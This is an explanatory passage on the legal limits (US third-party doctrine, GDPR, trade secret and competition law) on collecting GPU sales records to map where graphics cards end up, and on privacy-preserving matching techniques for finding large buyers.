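In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and police often need a warrant. But in the 1970s, the Supreme Court decided that people generally lose this protection for information they give to a business. It applied this "third-party doctrine" to bank records in *United States v. Miller* and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. Under the doctrine, a card buyer would have little ground to object if a shop gave its invoices to the government.

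The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery in Virginia, police had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of a credit union. The Court held that obtaining this location data was a search, even though the phones' owners had let Google collect it. It contrasted location histories with "telephone numbers and bank records", which reveal much less.

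According to TeachPrivacy (2026), a privacy law blog, the decision limits the doctrine in three ways that could exclude much of the data companies hold. The doctrine might no longer apply to data that form an exhaustive record of someone's life, that people can't avoid sharing in daily life, or that they regard as their own. An invoice for a graphics card fits none of these categories well, since it records one purchase and the seller created it for its own accounts. Someone might argue that the order history in an online shopping account is more personal, but for now sales records look much closer to the bank records in *Miller*.

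Even if buyers can't object, the government needs legal power to make sellers hand over their files. The Commerce Department's 2021 questionnaire was voluntary, and many companies left their customers out of their answers. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) notes that businesses are increasingly caught between their customers and police who want the customers' data, so some sellers would probably challenge a broad demand in court.

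European Union law is stricter about combining the records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, including sole traders, but not information about companies as such. It limits how organisations may reuse data collected for another purpose. A shop that took a customer's address to deliver a card can't simply pass it on for a national map. A government could require this by law, but it would have to show that the measure was necessary and proportionate. That would be hard to show when the data covers hundreds of thousands of people with one gaming card each.

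The GDPR has looser rules for statistics, provided there are safeguards such as removing names when they aren't needed. A table of cards per district would therefore be much easier to justify than a list of owners. The regulation also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Shops can keep invoices for tax purposes, but the warranty registration of a card from 2019 may already have been deleted. The government would also need its own reason to keep the finished map.

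Trade secret law protects a customer list if the list is valuable because competitors don't have it, and if the company takes reasonable care to keep it secret. In the EU, trade secret law does not override laws that require companies to give information to public authorities. The practical concern is that the list could leak, or that an official who has seen it could later take a job with a competitor. Contracts can also restrict disclosure. Samsung cited its contracts when it withheld customers' names in 2021, and companies would refuse to join a voluntary scheme for the same reason.

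### The tractor makers' map

Agricultural tractor makers once had a map much like the one in this example. The European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) describes how eight manufacturers and importers, with about 88% of the British market, had pooled their sales data since at least 1975. Most of the data came from the form dealers filled in to register a tractor for road use, which gave the model, the serial number, the dealer and the owner's postcode. Dealers also sent in a copy of the form for tractors that didn't need registering.

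A computer bureau turned the forms into reports. Each company could see its rivals' sales by model, dealer territory and small postcode area, and some national figures were available daily. This was possible because the market was small, at about 20,000 tractors a year, and because the companies wanted the information enough to pay for it.

They wanted it partly to watch each other. The European Commission found that the exchange broke competition law in so far as it identified individual competitors' sales. Established makers could see at once when a newcomer started selling in an area and defend their position. John Deere challenged the decision and lost in 1994 (*Opinion of Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer*, 1997). The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in 1998.

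The European Commission objected to industry-wide sales totals only when they covered fewer than ten tractors, because a company could then subtract its own sales and work out a rival's.

A similar minimum would remove most small sites, such as an office with four cards, from any map of graphics cards that sellers could see. The obvious solution is to send the files to a public body, such as a statistics office, that keeps the detailed map and shows sellers only large totals. Competition law is mainly meant to stop rivals from learning each other's business, so it is a much smaller obstacle under this arrangement.

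### Matching lists without showing them

Sellers could also let the government find large buyers without giving it their full customer lists. However, simply replacing each customer's VAT number with a scrambled code and comparing the codes would give little protection. A British VAT number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. Anyone who knows the scrambling method could scramble them all in about a second on a single modern graphics card, then look up each customer's code in the results.

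Private matching uses stronger methods. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes one of a family of techniques that identify entries appearing on at least a chosen number of lists while hiding the rest. In a simplified version for two lists, the sellers' software uses a secret key to choose a straight line through zero for each customer, and each seller sends in one point on that line. Seller 1 might send a height of 7 at position 1, and seller 2 a height of 14 at position 2. Both points lie on the same line through zero, so the office knows that the sellers share a customer. A point that matches no other looks like a random number. To require three or more lists, the software uses curves that take more points to determine.

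This method counts sellers, but mapping where GPUs end up requires counting cards. A university that bought 50 cards from one reseller would appear on only one list and stay hidden, while a gamer who bought one card from each of three shops could be reported. To set a threshold in cards, the sellers can add up their sales without revealing their individual figures. Suppose three sellers sold a company 3, 4 and 2 cards. Each seller splits its figure into three random pieces and sends one piece to each of three independent servers.

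| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 41 | −60 | 22 | 3 |
| Seller 2 | −15 | 30 | −11 | 4 |
| Seller 3 | 8 | 19 | −25 | 2 |
| Sum | 34 | −11 | −14 | 9 |

No server can work out any seller's figure from its own column. The servers then run a joint calculation that reveals only whether the three sums add up to at least eight. If they do, the office learns the company's identity. Real systems use very large numbers so that the pieces reveal nothing about the sellers' figures.

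This would protect nearly everyone who bought one or two cards, and sellers would learn nothing about each other's customers. It would also make the legal case easier, because the government could show that it collected only the names it needed. The sellers would still need a legal basis for taking part, and most buyers above the threshold would still be innocent, as in the earlier arithmetic on large purchases.

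Private matching can't correct the data that go into it. It normally needs identical entries, so if sellers used company names instead of tax numbers, they might find only 28% to 57% of the matches, as exact name matching did in the IBM tests. Nobody could review doubtful pairs by hand, because nobody would see them. False end-use statements would also go uncorrected, and a resold card would still count towards its first buyer.

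The usual guarantees also assume that participants follow the rules. The 2025 paper's security model allows for participants who try to learn other people's data but "will not deviate from the execution steps". A reseller helping a smuggler could leave that customer off its list. To catch this, the office would have to audit a sample of invoices at each seller, much as AMD planned to check whether its distributors had sold to the customers they reported.
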